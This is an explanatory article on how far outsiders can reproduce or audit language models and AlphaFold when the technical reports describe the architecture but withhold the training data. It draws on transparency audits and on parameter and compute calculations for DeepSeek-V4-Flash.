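# Reproducing and auditing AI models whose technical reports describe the architecture but omit the training data

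## What a model report contains and what it leaves out

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. A company or research group that releases one usually also publishes a technical report describing the model's design, its scores on standard tests and some details of its training. Many developers also let anyone download the finished model. Hardly any publish the training text, and few describe it in enough detail for someone else to collect it again.

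An architecture report describes a model's design in detail but leaves out most of the information about its training data. Outsiders can run the released model, examine its components and build an untrained copy from the description, but they cannot repeat the training. If the model does well on an exam, they also cannot simply look up whether the exam questions were in the training text. This matters to researchers and engineers who want to reproduce a model, or at least the part that made it perform well, and to auditors who want to check a developer's claims. How much they can do depends on exactly what the developer wrote down.

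### The network and its weights

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and replaces every token with its number in a fixed list. Developers usually make this list before training starts. They begin with single characters or bytes, find the pair that most often appears side by side in a sample of text, and add that pair to the list as a new token. They repeat this until the list reaches the size they want, typically between thirty thousand and a few hundred thousand entries. Common words end up as one token, while a rare surname may take four or five.

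The network then replaces each token number with a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In most current models, each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention lets the model use information from other positions in the text while it processes a token. For every token, the network computes three more vectors, called the query, key and value. It multiplies the current token's query q with the key kⱼ of each token j up to that point, and gives token j a share proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in q. The shares add up to one, and the network uses them as weights to sum the value vectors. In a sentence about a violin and its case, a later "it" can thus take in information about whichever of the two got the larger share. The feed-forward block then transforms each vector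 separately. After the last layer, the network assigns every entry in the token list a probability of coming next.

Many recent models replace the single feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, which consists of parallel blocks and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. As Türkoğlu explains in *The novelty exposed* (2026), a model can then hold more parameters than it uses for any one token.

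The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how long its vectors are, how many experts it uses, and how the parts are ordered. Its description fits on a page or two, and a competent engineer can turn it into code. The weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. A network with the right architecture and random weights produces gibberish. A model has open weights when people can download the trained weights, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either its training data or the means to obtain it.

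Published architectures are also quite similar to one another. Türkoğlu examined the reference code in Hugging Face's transformers library, a public collection of model implementations, and found that 39 of the 48 language-model architectures added in 2025 took at least two of their three core blocks from another model, most often Meta's Llama. The attention code for Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines, two changed lines and a switch that is off by default. Some of this similarity comes from how the library is written, because its maintainers began around 2024 to write new models as edits of old ones. Even two changed lines can also matter a great deal in training. Still, models with nearly the same code also differ in data, training and scale, which an architecture report may cover in much less detail.

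### From pretraining to post-training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model predicts each token in a stretch of text from the tokens before it. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is small. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch of text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a widely used rule of thumb from 2022, the best use of a fixed computing budget is roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter. Recent production models use hundreds to thousands, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), because the extra training produces a model that is cheaper to run. The corpus therefore contains trillions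 of tokens.

What comes out is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Mid-training comes next. The term reportedly comes from a mid-2024 OpenAI job advertisement, according to *OctoThinker* (2025). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still lacks a standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that has less data than the first and more than the second. The model still learns from general text, but with a larger share of specialised material such as code, mathematics and question-and-answer text. Developers also use the stage to lengthen the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, beyond the 4,000 to 8,000 tokens common in early pretraining. They also shrink each weight adjustment because large steps risk instability once a model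 is close to a good solution, as the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Because the boundary between stages is loose, a report's token count for "pretraining" may or may not include the mid-training data.

Post-training shapes how the model behaves. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict tokens, but from example answers to requests. Developers then often collect preferences by having a person or another model pick the better of two answers, and train the model to produce the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

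The Chinese developer DeepSeek is unusually open about how much computing time each stage of training took. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, collects the figures for DeepSeek-V3, in hours of running time on a single graphics chip: 2,664,000 for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 for extending the context and 5,000 for post-training. Pretraining took about 96% of the total. DeepSeek then turned the V3 base model into DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The center estimates that this took roughly 147,000 more hours. The fine-tuning examples for R1 contained about 4 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the size of the pretraining corpus. A small set of data late in training can evidently change a model's behaviour a lot, so even a perfect description of the pretraining corpus would leave out some of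 what the model learned from.

### What counts as training data

The term "training data" covers material from several different kinds of sources. The Stanford center and colleagues elsewhere run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose. Its scoring guide lists six main ways developers get data: taking existing public datasets, crawling the web, using records from their own products, licensing material from others, paying people to write or annotate, and generating text with a model. A seventh category covers any other method.

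Web text makes up most of a typical pretraining corpus. Some developers run their own crawlers, and others start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Most then discard a large part of the text by removing duplicates, spam and pages in unwanted languages, and often by keeping only pages that a quality classifier rates highly. Two developers who start from Common Crawl can therefore end up with very different corpora.

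Licensed text comes from sources such as news publishers and online platforms. Outsiders know little about the licensing contracts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that only one of 13 companies, IBM, named its licensed sources, despite wide press coverage of such deals. User data means the prompts, chats and files that people give to a company's products. It is the hardest kind of data to replace because nobody outside the company has it.

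Training data can contain synthetic text, meaning text written by a model, even when the developer didn't add it deliberately. DeepSeek says that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. It also says that some of those web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have gained abilities from them indirectly. The Stanford team gave DeepSeek no point for describing how it acquired its data, because DeepSeek had not made clear whether it crawled the pages and books itself or took them from existing datasets, and had not fully accounted for the data behind R1.

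Human data consists of the example answers people write, the ratings they give, and the instructions they receive. The instructions are included because they determine what counts as the better answer, and the Index scores them separately.

Of all the training data, reinforcement-learning tasks least resemble a collection of text. Each task pairs a request with a grader. The grader may be a short program that compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, a set of tests that code must pass, or a second model that scores answers to open-ended questions using a scoring sheet. The model learns from attempts it writes during training, so that text does not exist beforehand, and the grader determines which attempts count as good. Using the same prompts with a different grader is therefore a different training stage. None of the Index's twelve data-acquisition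 indicators explicitly covers graders.

### How much developers disclose

The most detailed recent count is in *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), which audits what developers have published about pretraining. Before scoring anything, Islam and Zaman picked 24 of the Index's 100 indicators that bear on pretraining. They applied these to 41 model entries from 17 families, where an entry is one release or a group of variants with shared documentation. Their main evidence was each entry's technical report and the official material attached to it, such as model cards, dataset documentation and code. An entry earned one point for each requirement it met in full.

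Fourteen of the entries are fully open, and the other 27 have open weights but little else. The open-weight entries averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and the best got 10. The fully open entries averaged 16.07, and the worst got 14. Some of that gap follows from the definitions, because releasing data and code earns points and also helps qualify a model as fully open. The scores on individual requirements are more informative than the averages.

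| Requirement | Open-weight entries that met it (of 27) | Fully open entries that met it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of training | 27 | 14 |
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each data-processing step | 14 | 14 |
| Type and number of chips | 9 | 10 |
| How each processing step works | 6 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Shares of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
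| Computation used in the final run | 0 | 2 |
| Shares of each domain | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to replicate the data | 0 | 14 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

Developers of open-weight models usually disclose how many trillions of tokens they trained on. But none of the 27 gave the corpus's composition by domain to the required standard, described the data well enough for an outsider to replicate it, or released training code. Islam and Zaman point out that the size of a corpus does not establish where its contents came from or how they were distributed.

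A zero in the table does not always mean that the developer disclosed nothing, though. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for pretraining Llama 3.1, but got no point because it did not explain how it measured or estimated the figure. It also got no point for searching its corpus for runs of eight tokens that matched test questions, because it published results for key benchmarks but not for every evaluation in the report. Zeros in the fully open column can also mislead, because anyone can download such a corpus and count the languages in it, even if the developer never published the count.

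The Llama series shows that a total score can hide changes in what a company discloses. For Llama 1, in 2023, Meta named seven sources and their shares: Common Crawl 67%, C4 (a cleaned-up extract of Common Crawl) 15%, GitHub, Wikipedia and books 4.5% each, scientific papers from arXiv 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. For Llama 2, later that year, it described only a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, in 2024, it gave four broad categories: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The total score fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. Points for data processing fell from 3 to 0, then returned to 3 when Meta again explained how it had filtered and cleaned the text. Points for data acquisition fell from 2 to 1 to 0. The Llama 3.1 report therefore contains a fair amount of information about how Meta processed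 its text, but almost none about where the text came from.

Across 24 comparisons between consecutive releases, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's six entries scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3, the last for a version of DeepSeek-V4. Alibaba's Qwen dropped from 5 to 3 and later returned to 5. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, scored one point, for stating its training stages.

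The audit probably overstates these falls somewhat. Islam and Zaman credited earlier documentation to a later model only where the developer stated that it still applied, so a company that kept its data pipeline without saying so lost points. They also judged all documents as they stood at the time of the audit, which gave older releases more time to accumulate supporting material. ChatGPT did the first pass of the scoring. Both authors then checked every decision, but the second worked from the existing records, so the audit does not measure how often two independent readers would agree.

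Türkoğlu studied a random sample of 40 release reports from the 64 eligible ones linked from the transformers library. Two language models from different companies read each report independently and had to support every judgement with a quotation, which a script then looked up in the text. A third model settled disagreements. By this count, 29 of the 40 reports give the number of pretraining tokens, 12 give the computation used, and two describe the data mixture, the share of the corpus that comes from each source, fully enough for another party to rebuild it. Only the report on OLMoE, a fully open mixture-of-experts model, gives all three. It includes a table of the mixture and gives a total of 5.133 trillion tokens and a training time of about ten days on 256 chips.

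The count of two is uncertain. The two models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce), was 0.81 on token counts and 0.88 on computation, but only 0.30 on the data mixture. Türkoğlu calls the result "the least certain number in the paper", and no human has yet checked the coding. The count is also hard to reconcile with the other audit. Türkoğlu's final coding records no description of the data for OLMo and GPT-NeoX, two fully open models whose data Islam and Zaman count as replicable. The most likely reason is that Türkoğlu's coders saw only the report, while Islam and Zaman also consulted repositories and dataset documentation, though a misreading is also possible. The exact count matters less than the other results of the same coding, in which 31 of the 40 reports describe the mixture partially and seven not at all. Even if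 the true count were much higher than two, the typical report would still describe the mixture in too little detail to build from.

Both studies can count only what existing reports contain. Türkoğlu had to leave out 80 of the library's 171 architectures because their documentation links to no paper. The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this limit by scoring companies on everything they publish about their flagship model, from training data to the effects on society. In the 2025 edition, training data was again among the weakest subjects. Wan and colleagues report that the 13 companies scored on average 31% of the available points for data acquisition and 15% for data properties, which cover size, languages, domains, outside access and replicability. Eight of the 13 scored zero on data properties. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release their models' weights but ranked in the bottom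 half overall. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its data, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes.

The Index's main finding, that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, is weaker than it looks. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions; 55 were new, and the team deliberately made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed, and four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) all scored in the bottom half. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to fill in a disclosure report, down from 74% the year before. When the Index team has to compile the report itself, the company's score tends to be around half as high.

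Comparing only the nine companies that appear in both editions removes one of these problems. Seven of them scored lower in 2025, while IBM rose 31 points and the enterprise AI company Writer rose 16. The average score of the nine fell by roughly six points, about a third of the headline drop, and the stricter indicators could account for some of that. The strongest evidence of decline comes from individual items where the question stayed comparable. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its corpus size as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025. Meta once listed Llama's data sources individually but published no technical report for Llama 4.

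## Four meanings of reproducing a model

When a team trains a model from a published report and says it has reproduced the original, the claim could mean any of four different things.

Exact reproduction means repeating the training run and getting the same weights, bit for bit. Anyone with both weight files can check for a match by comparing their hashes, short codes that in practice match only when the files are identical.

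Behavioural reproduction means training a new model that behaves like the original across a wide range of inputs, whatever its weights. To show this, the team must compare the two models' answers one by one on a large and varied set of inputs, including unusual inputs and some that the team did not use during development. Some answers will always differ, so a reasonable standard is that the new model differs from the original no more than two runs of the original recipe would differ from each other.

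Score reproduction means matching the original model's scores on named benchmarks. The team has to use the same questions, prompts and scoring rules for both models, and it should train its own model several times, since a single run can match by luck. This is a much weaker result, because two models that each get 70% of the questions right may both be right on as few as 40% of them.

Reproducing a finding means showing again that a stated change, such as a new attention design, has the claimed effect. The team trains pairs of models that differ only in that change, repeats this with several seeds (the numbers that start a run's random choices), and checks that the effect has the same direction and roughly the same size. The team doesn't have to match any existing model, so it can use a smaller network and a different corpus. An architecture report is most useful for this kind of reproduction.

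### What existing standards require

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that address the same question with their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery's 2016 definitions used the two terms the other way round.

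Under the National Academies' definitions, exact reproduction is the strictest form of reproducibility. A team that retrains a model on the original data with a new seed can still claim reproducibility if its results fall within an agreed range of variation and researchers understand the numerical causes. A team that collects a substitute corpus is attempting a replication, which can succeed to varying degrees. Economists face a similar problem with nonpublic databases that keep growing. A later researcher cannot recover the dataset behind an old result but can study the same question with a new one.

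NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that separates new architectures from new models. A full description is enough for a new architecture, but for a new model authors should provide either access to it or a way to reproduce it, such as an open dataset or instructions for constructing one. A developer that releases an architecture report and open weights meets both standards without disclosing any data. Outsiders can use the weights to check the scores. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) ran the public weights of the fully open model OLMo 2 1B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and got the published 26.9% exactly. Such a check verifies a result but doesn't show how to train a model that achieves it.

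The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more. Under its Open Source AI Definition, developers must release the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". They may withhold data they cannot legally share, but they must describe where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. A typical architecture report doesn't meet the requirements for code or data. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

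The definition does not specify how close "substantially equivalent" is, but the most natural reading is behavioural reproduction, because people who want to study or modify a system care about more than its benchmark scores. The phrase cannot mean exact reproduction, because the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that the definition enables full reproducibility without requiring it, and that even a system's creators struggle to repeat its training reliably. Reproducing a finding would not be enough, since the test concerns a whole system.

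The organisation's example allows something looser, though. A developer with private medical records should describe them well enough for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The hospital's model would do the same job, but because it learned from different people, it would presumably give different answers in some individual cases. An earlier draft explicitly allowed this with the phrase "the same or similar data". In practice the requirement lies somewhere between behavioural and score reproduction, and the definition sets no numerical threshold.

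### Why the same data can produce different weights

Even a team with the complete corpus would probably not get the original weights. Training involves chance at two main points, when the program sets the initial weights and when it shuffles the data. Publishing the seed, the number from which a random-number generator calculates its sequence, may not remove this variation. Donaghy and colleagues explain that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences from the same seed. Standard data-loading software also changes the order of the batches when the number of chips changes.

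Rounding can also make two runs on the same machine, with the same data and seed, differ in the last digits. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel workers. *DASH* (2026) describes how, in the fastest standard method for one part of training, the workers add their contributions to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which can change from run to run.

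Rounding differences between runs grow because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in rounding produce meaningfully different models.

Developers can prevent this by fixing the order of every sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that does so with little loss of speed, which helps DeepSeek trace faults in its training. Outsiders cannot use it to repeat the run because they lack the data. Such software also usually guarantees the same result only on the same hardware and software, so an auditor with different chips could not use it to confirm how a model was made.

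Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, a model from the company Gensyn with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. To make the training reproducible bit for bit, they fixed the order of the data, the order of every sum and the method of generating random numbers. They released the corpus, the code, a copy of the model every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can replay any one of the 80,957 steps on a single consumer machine and check that the result matches exactly. One machine could not feasibly replay the whole run, so the scheme relies on many auditors who together cover every step.

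Training with this method was about five times slower than with optimised standard software on the same 48 chips. Partly for that reason, the team trained its model on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B. The model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. The slowdown may shrink quickly. *CertiSum* (2026) reports bit-identical training on AMD and NVIDIA chips with a four-bit number format, often at higher speed than ordinary 16-bit training. Exact reproduction is therefore possible, but only if the developer plans for it before training and publishes everything.

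### How much runs differ

For the other three meanings, how close a match should be depends on how much runs of the same recipe vary. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a small example with a 300-million-parameter model. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. With five runs each, the three figures are too close to tell apart. Either source alone evidently produces about as much variation as both together, so fixing only one would not reduce the variation much.

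Models with similar scores can also give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same 300-billion-token corpus, code and settings, but different seeds. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size, except in two runs of the largest model where the loss had suddenly spiked. Agreement between two runs' answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions, where chance alone would produce about 25% agreement, that means two runs gave the same answer only about 62% of the time.

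Stronger models must agree more than this on easy tests. If two models each get 95% of the questions right, they agree on at least 90%. But high scores don't guarantee that the models agree outside the test or have a similar internal structure. Each layer usually runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tried to match the heads of small models trained with different seeds. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the heads in the first layer of an eight-layer model averaged 1.0, while those in the fifth averaged about 0.70. An auditor who studies a rebuilt model's components may therefore find mechanisms that the original lacks.

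The number of runs matters for scores too. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order stayed fixed. This may be consistent with *PolyPythias*, because the same spread can be small compared with the gap between a tiny model and a larger one but large compared with the gap between two competing architectures.

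In a fine-tuning project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that scores varied between random seeds by roughly twice the ±3.4 points expected from the benchmark's limited number of questions. The usual error bar reflects only the choice of questions, so it would have made many chance differences look real. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that repeating a large language model's training with different seeds costs too much, so probably nobody outside the developer knows the right error bar for such a model. A team that comes within a point of a large model's published score therefore cannot tell whether a second run of the original would have come as close.

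Findings are easier to test, because researchers can compare models within each pair. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether models benefit from training briefly on artificial symbol sequences before training on ordinary text. Across three seeds, the models without this first stage averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks. Adding it raised the averages by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, which is good evidence of a real gain in that setting. But on a grammar test the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a team with one seed could have reported either a benefit or a loss.

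### AlphaFold, a model with mostly public data

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* points out that DeepMind published a detailed description of AlphaFold 2 and its weights, but not the training code or the prepared data. Most of the underlying data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures.

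The OpenFold group wrote its own training code to retrain AlphaFold 2. It had the experimental structures but had to regenerate two other kinds of data. The first was alignments, which line up each protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. OpenFold's collection, OpenProteinSet, contains about 5 million alignments, and *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* puts the computation at millions of processor hours. The second was predicted structures for proteins whose real structures were unknown. AlphaFold 2's developers had made such predictions with an early version of their model and then trained on them.

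*OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes how OpenFold produced the 270,000 predicted structures in its training data. The group used AlphaFold 2's released weights to predict them because training its own early model would have cost too much. OpenFold's network started from random weights, but it was trained partly on the outputs of AlphaFold 2, the model it was meant to reproduce.

The group trained OpenFold on 44 graphics chips and published this result in August 2023, about two years after AlphaFold 2 was described. On 90 protein domains from CASP15, a blind test of structure prediction, OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, according to *OpenProteinSet*. OpenFold did at least as well on 45 of them. This is a convincing score reproduction, although each average has a confidence interval of about five points either way, so the test could miss a small real difference.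 The group could also study variation between runs with less computation than most language-model developers need. AlphaFold 2's network reaches as much as 90% of its final accuracy in under 3% of the training time, and the group trained 15 versions with different seeds for a fraction of the full run.

Other researchers later found the substitute data useful. The fold-switching study examined proteins that can take two different shapes. Its researchers needed to know whether AlphaFold 2 had been trained on both shapes, so they looked up the structures in OpenFold's list of 132,000 protein chains and found all of them. That makes it likely, but not certain, that the structures were in AlphaFold 2's training data too.

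AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, came out in May 2024. Several groups built similar models from its published description. Boltz-1 appeared later that year, and ByteDance released Protenix in January 2025. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* reports accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's on CASP15 and on a varied test set. Boltz-1's developers made their own changes to the published architecture, data preparation and training.

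Independent tests found that gaps remained. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that AlphaFold 3 slightly outperformed three models with similar designs, possibly because of differences in training time or in how developers sampled the data. The gap also depended on the task. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found that AlphaFold 3 generally beat the reimplementations Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors bind to their targets. A match on broad averages was therefore not enough for behavioural reproduction. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 itself can rank a different prediction first when run with the same seed on different hardware, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

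In February 2026 ByteDance released Protenix-v1. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) relays the company's report that it outperforms AlphaFold 3 across diverse benchmarks with the same training data cutoff, a similar model size and the same computing budget per prediction. This is better than a reproduction for someone who needs accurate structures, but Protenix-v1 is still a different model from the one an auditor of AlphaFold 3 wants to understand.

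### The argument that a report is enough

AlphaFold is the best case for the view that a skilled team can rebuild a model from a detailed report. The argument has four premises:

1. The report fixes the architecture.
2. The report fixes the training procedure.
3. Outsiders can obtain equivalent data.
4. The remaining differences do not matter.

Whether a difference from the original matters depends on the kind of reproduction. For exact reproduction, even the order of floating-point additions matters. A team reproducing a benchmark score can ignore any difference that leaves the result within the normal variation between runs. A team reproducing a finding that compares two models can ignore many differences that affect both models equally.

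AlphaFold 2 met the first two premises well enough for the OpenFold team to write working training code and follow the published schedule. It also met the premise about data, but only because the experimental structures were public, the team had the resources to compute the alignments, and the released weights could be used to generate the predicted structures. The remaining differences did not noticeably affect the average score on CASP15. AlphaFold 3's description was also detailed enough for several groups to build closely related models, but differences in training and data sampling may explain its early lead, and the gap on antibodies would matter to anyone designing them.

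Language-model reports usually describe the architecture, but the training data is much harder to reconstruct. Common Crawl is as public as the Protein Data Bank, but outsiders rarely know exactly which parts of it a developer kept. It also doesn't contain the developer's user data, human ratings or reinforcement-learning graders.

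## What an architecture report lets outsiders calculate, build and test

Without the training data, readers of an architecture report can still check many of the developer's figures and test the report's design ideas on other text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which DeepSeek released with open weights in April 2026, is a good model for this because *DeepSeek-V4* gives the size of nearly every part of the network.

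### Counting the parameters

V4-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with 43 layers. Each layer has 256 routed experts, which each process only some of the tokens, and one shared expert, which processes every token. The vectors that pass between layers have 4,096 entries, and those inside an expert have 2,048.

DeepSeek uses a common type of feed-forward block called SwiGLU, which contains three matrices. Two of them each turn the 4,096-entry vector into a 2,048-entry one. The block passes one of the results through a smooth curve, multiplies the two together entry by entry, and uses the third matrix to get back to 4,096 entries. One expert therefore has

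3 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 25,165,824 parameters,

and all the experts together have

43 × 257 × 25,165,824 ≈ 278.1 billion.

DeepSeek gives the total as 284 billion, so the experts account for about 98% of it.

Attention makes up most of the rest. Each layer has 64 attention heads, which use 512-entry vectors. To compute the queries, the network reduces its 4,096-entry vector to 1,024 entries and then expands it to 64 × 512 = 32,768, which takes about 38 million parameters. Converting the heads' results back to 4,096 entries, in two steps, takes about 67 million. Over 43 layers, that adds up to 4.5 billion. The vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so the tables that convert token numbers into vectors and final vectors into token scores add about 1 billion. This brings the total to 283.7 billion, and small parts such as the routers can plausibly account for the remainder.

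DeepSeek's total probably leaves out an extra module that V4-Flash uses during training to predict one token further ahead. With a full set of experts, that module would add about 6.5 billion parameters and push the count past 290 billion, which would no longer closely match DeepSeek's figure.

DeepSeek also states that V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for any one token. Each token goes through six of the competing experts and the shared one, which gives

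43 × 7 × 25,165,824 ≈ 7.6 billion.

The other 5.4 billion are mostly the attention matrices and token tables, which the model uses for every token. They make up about 2% of its parameters but more than 40% of the active ones. The same calculation gives 1,551 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters in the larger V4-Pro, and 28 billion of its 49 billion active ones.

Engineers can use such a count to catch mistakes in their own version of the network. The released weights allow a stricter test. They fit only if the network's matrices have the right shapes, and the network gives the same answers as DeepSeek's only if its operations are also right. Engineers can also use the count to work out what hardware they need. DeepSeek stores the 256 competing experts in each layer as four-bit numbers, or half a byte per parameter, so these experts alone take up about 139 gigabytes.

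### Estimating the training computation

For each token, the network multiplies nearly every active parameter by some number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A standard estimate of training computation is therefore six operations per active parameter per token. V4-Flash trained on 32 trillion tokens, which gives

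6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a fifteenth of the figure Meta reported for Llama 3.1 and about three quarters of what the formula gives for DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token. If V4-Flash trained as efficiently as V3 on the same chips, it took about 2 million chip-hours, compared with V3's 2.7 million.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention. This step has no parameters, and in an ordinary network the number of operations it needs per token grows with the length of the text. For example, V4-Flash has 35% as many active parameters as the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, so judged by parameter count alone, it would need 35% as many operations per token. DeepSeek estimates that it needs 10% as many when the context is a million tokens long, because V4's attention compares each token with far fewer entries.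 The training description implies that V4-Flash saw most of its data in sequences of 64,000 tokens or more, but DeepSeek doesn't give the number of tokens at each length, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact correction.

The figure of 2.5 × 10²⁴ is a reasonable estimate of the computation needed for one pass through the pretraining data, but probably well below the total used to develop the model. It excludes the module that predicts further ahead and the extra work done when the loss suddenly jumped, when DeepSeek's software went back a short way and continued in a safer mode that ran about 20% slower. It also excludes the work after pretraining, when DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, put each through reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them. Any experiments DeepSeek ran before settling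 on the design are left out too.

### Precise settings and vague data

DeepSeek gives similar detail about how it trained V4-Flash. The settings include the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch, and the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments.

| Setting | Value for V4-Flash |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Muon for most weights; AdamW for the token tables and normalisation weights |
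| Muon | Momentum 0.95, weight decay 0.1, typical update size rescaled to 0.18 |
| AdamW | β₁ 0.9, β₂ 0.95, ε 10⁻²⁰, weight decay 0.1 |
| Learning rate | Rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps; falls to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ near the end, along a cosine curve |
| Batch size | Grows to 75.5 million tokens |
| Sequence length | 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and 1 million |
| Attention | Dense for the first trillion tokens; sparse from the 64,000-token stage |
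| Balancing of experts | Bias update speed 0.001; balance loss weight 0.0001 |
| Weight of the further-ahead prediction | 0.3; 0.1 once the learning rate starts to fall |
| Limits on values inside experts | Linear part between −10 and 10; gate at most 10 |

The report omits a few details, including the starting batch size and exactly when the learning rate begins to fall. DeepSeek refers readers to V3 for architectural details it does not specify. An experienced team could fill most of these gaps with sensible guesses and small experiments.

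DeepSeek's data section is two paragraphs long. DeepSeek started with V3's corpus and made it larger and more varied. It filtered out bulk-generated and templated web pages, and collected more multilingual text and long documents, especially scientific papers and technical reports. During mid-training, it added examples of models acting as agents. The final corpus has more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". The second paragraph covers how DeepSeek split the text into tokens and packed documents together.

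DeepSeek gives no shares for these categories and names no sources. Even if DeepSeek kept all 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's corpus, more than half of V4-Flash's training tokens must have been new or repeated text. DeepSeek gives the peak batch size to three digits, but a team building a similar corpus would not know whether code should make up 10% or 40% of the text.

Even so, other developers can test the methods. DeepSeek describes two remedies for the sudden jumps in loss. One makes the router choose experts using slightly older weights, and the other applies the limits in the table's last row. It found that both worked without lowering performance, but says it does not fully understand why.

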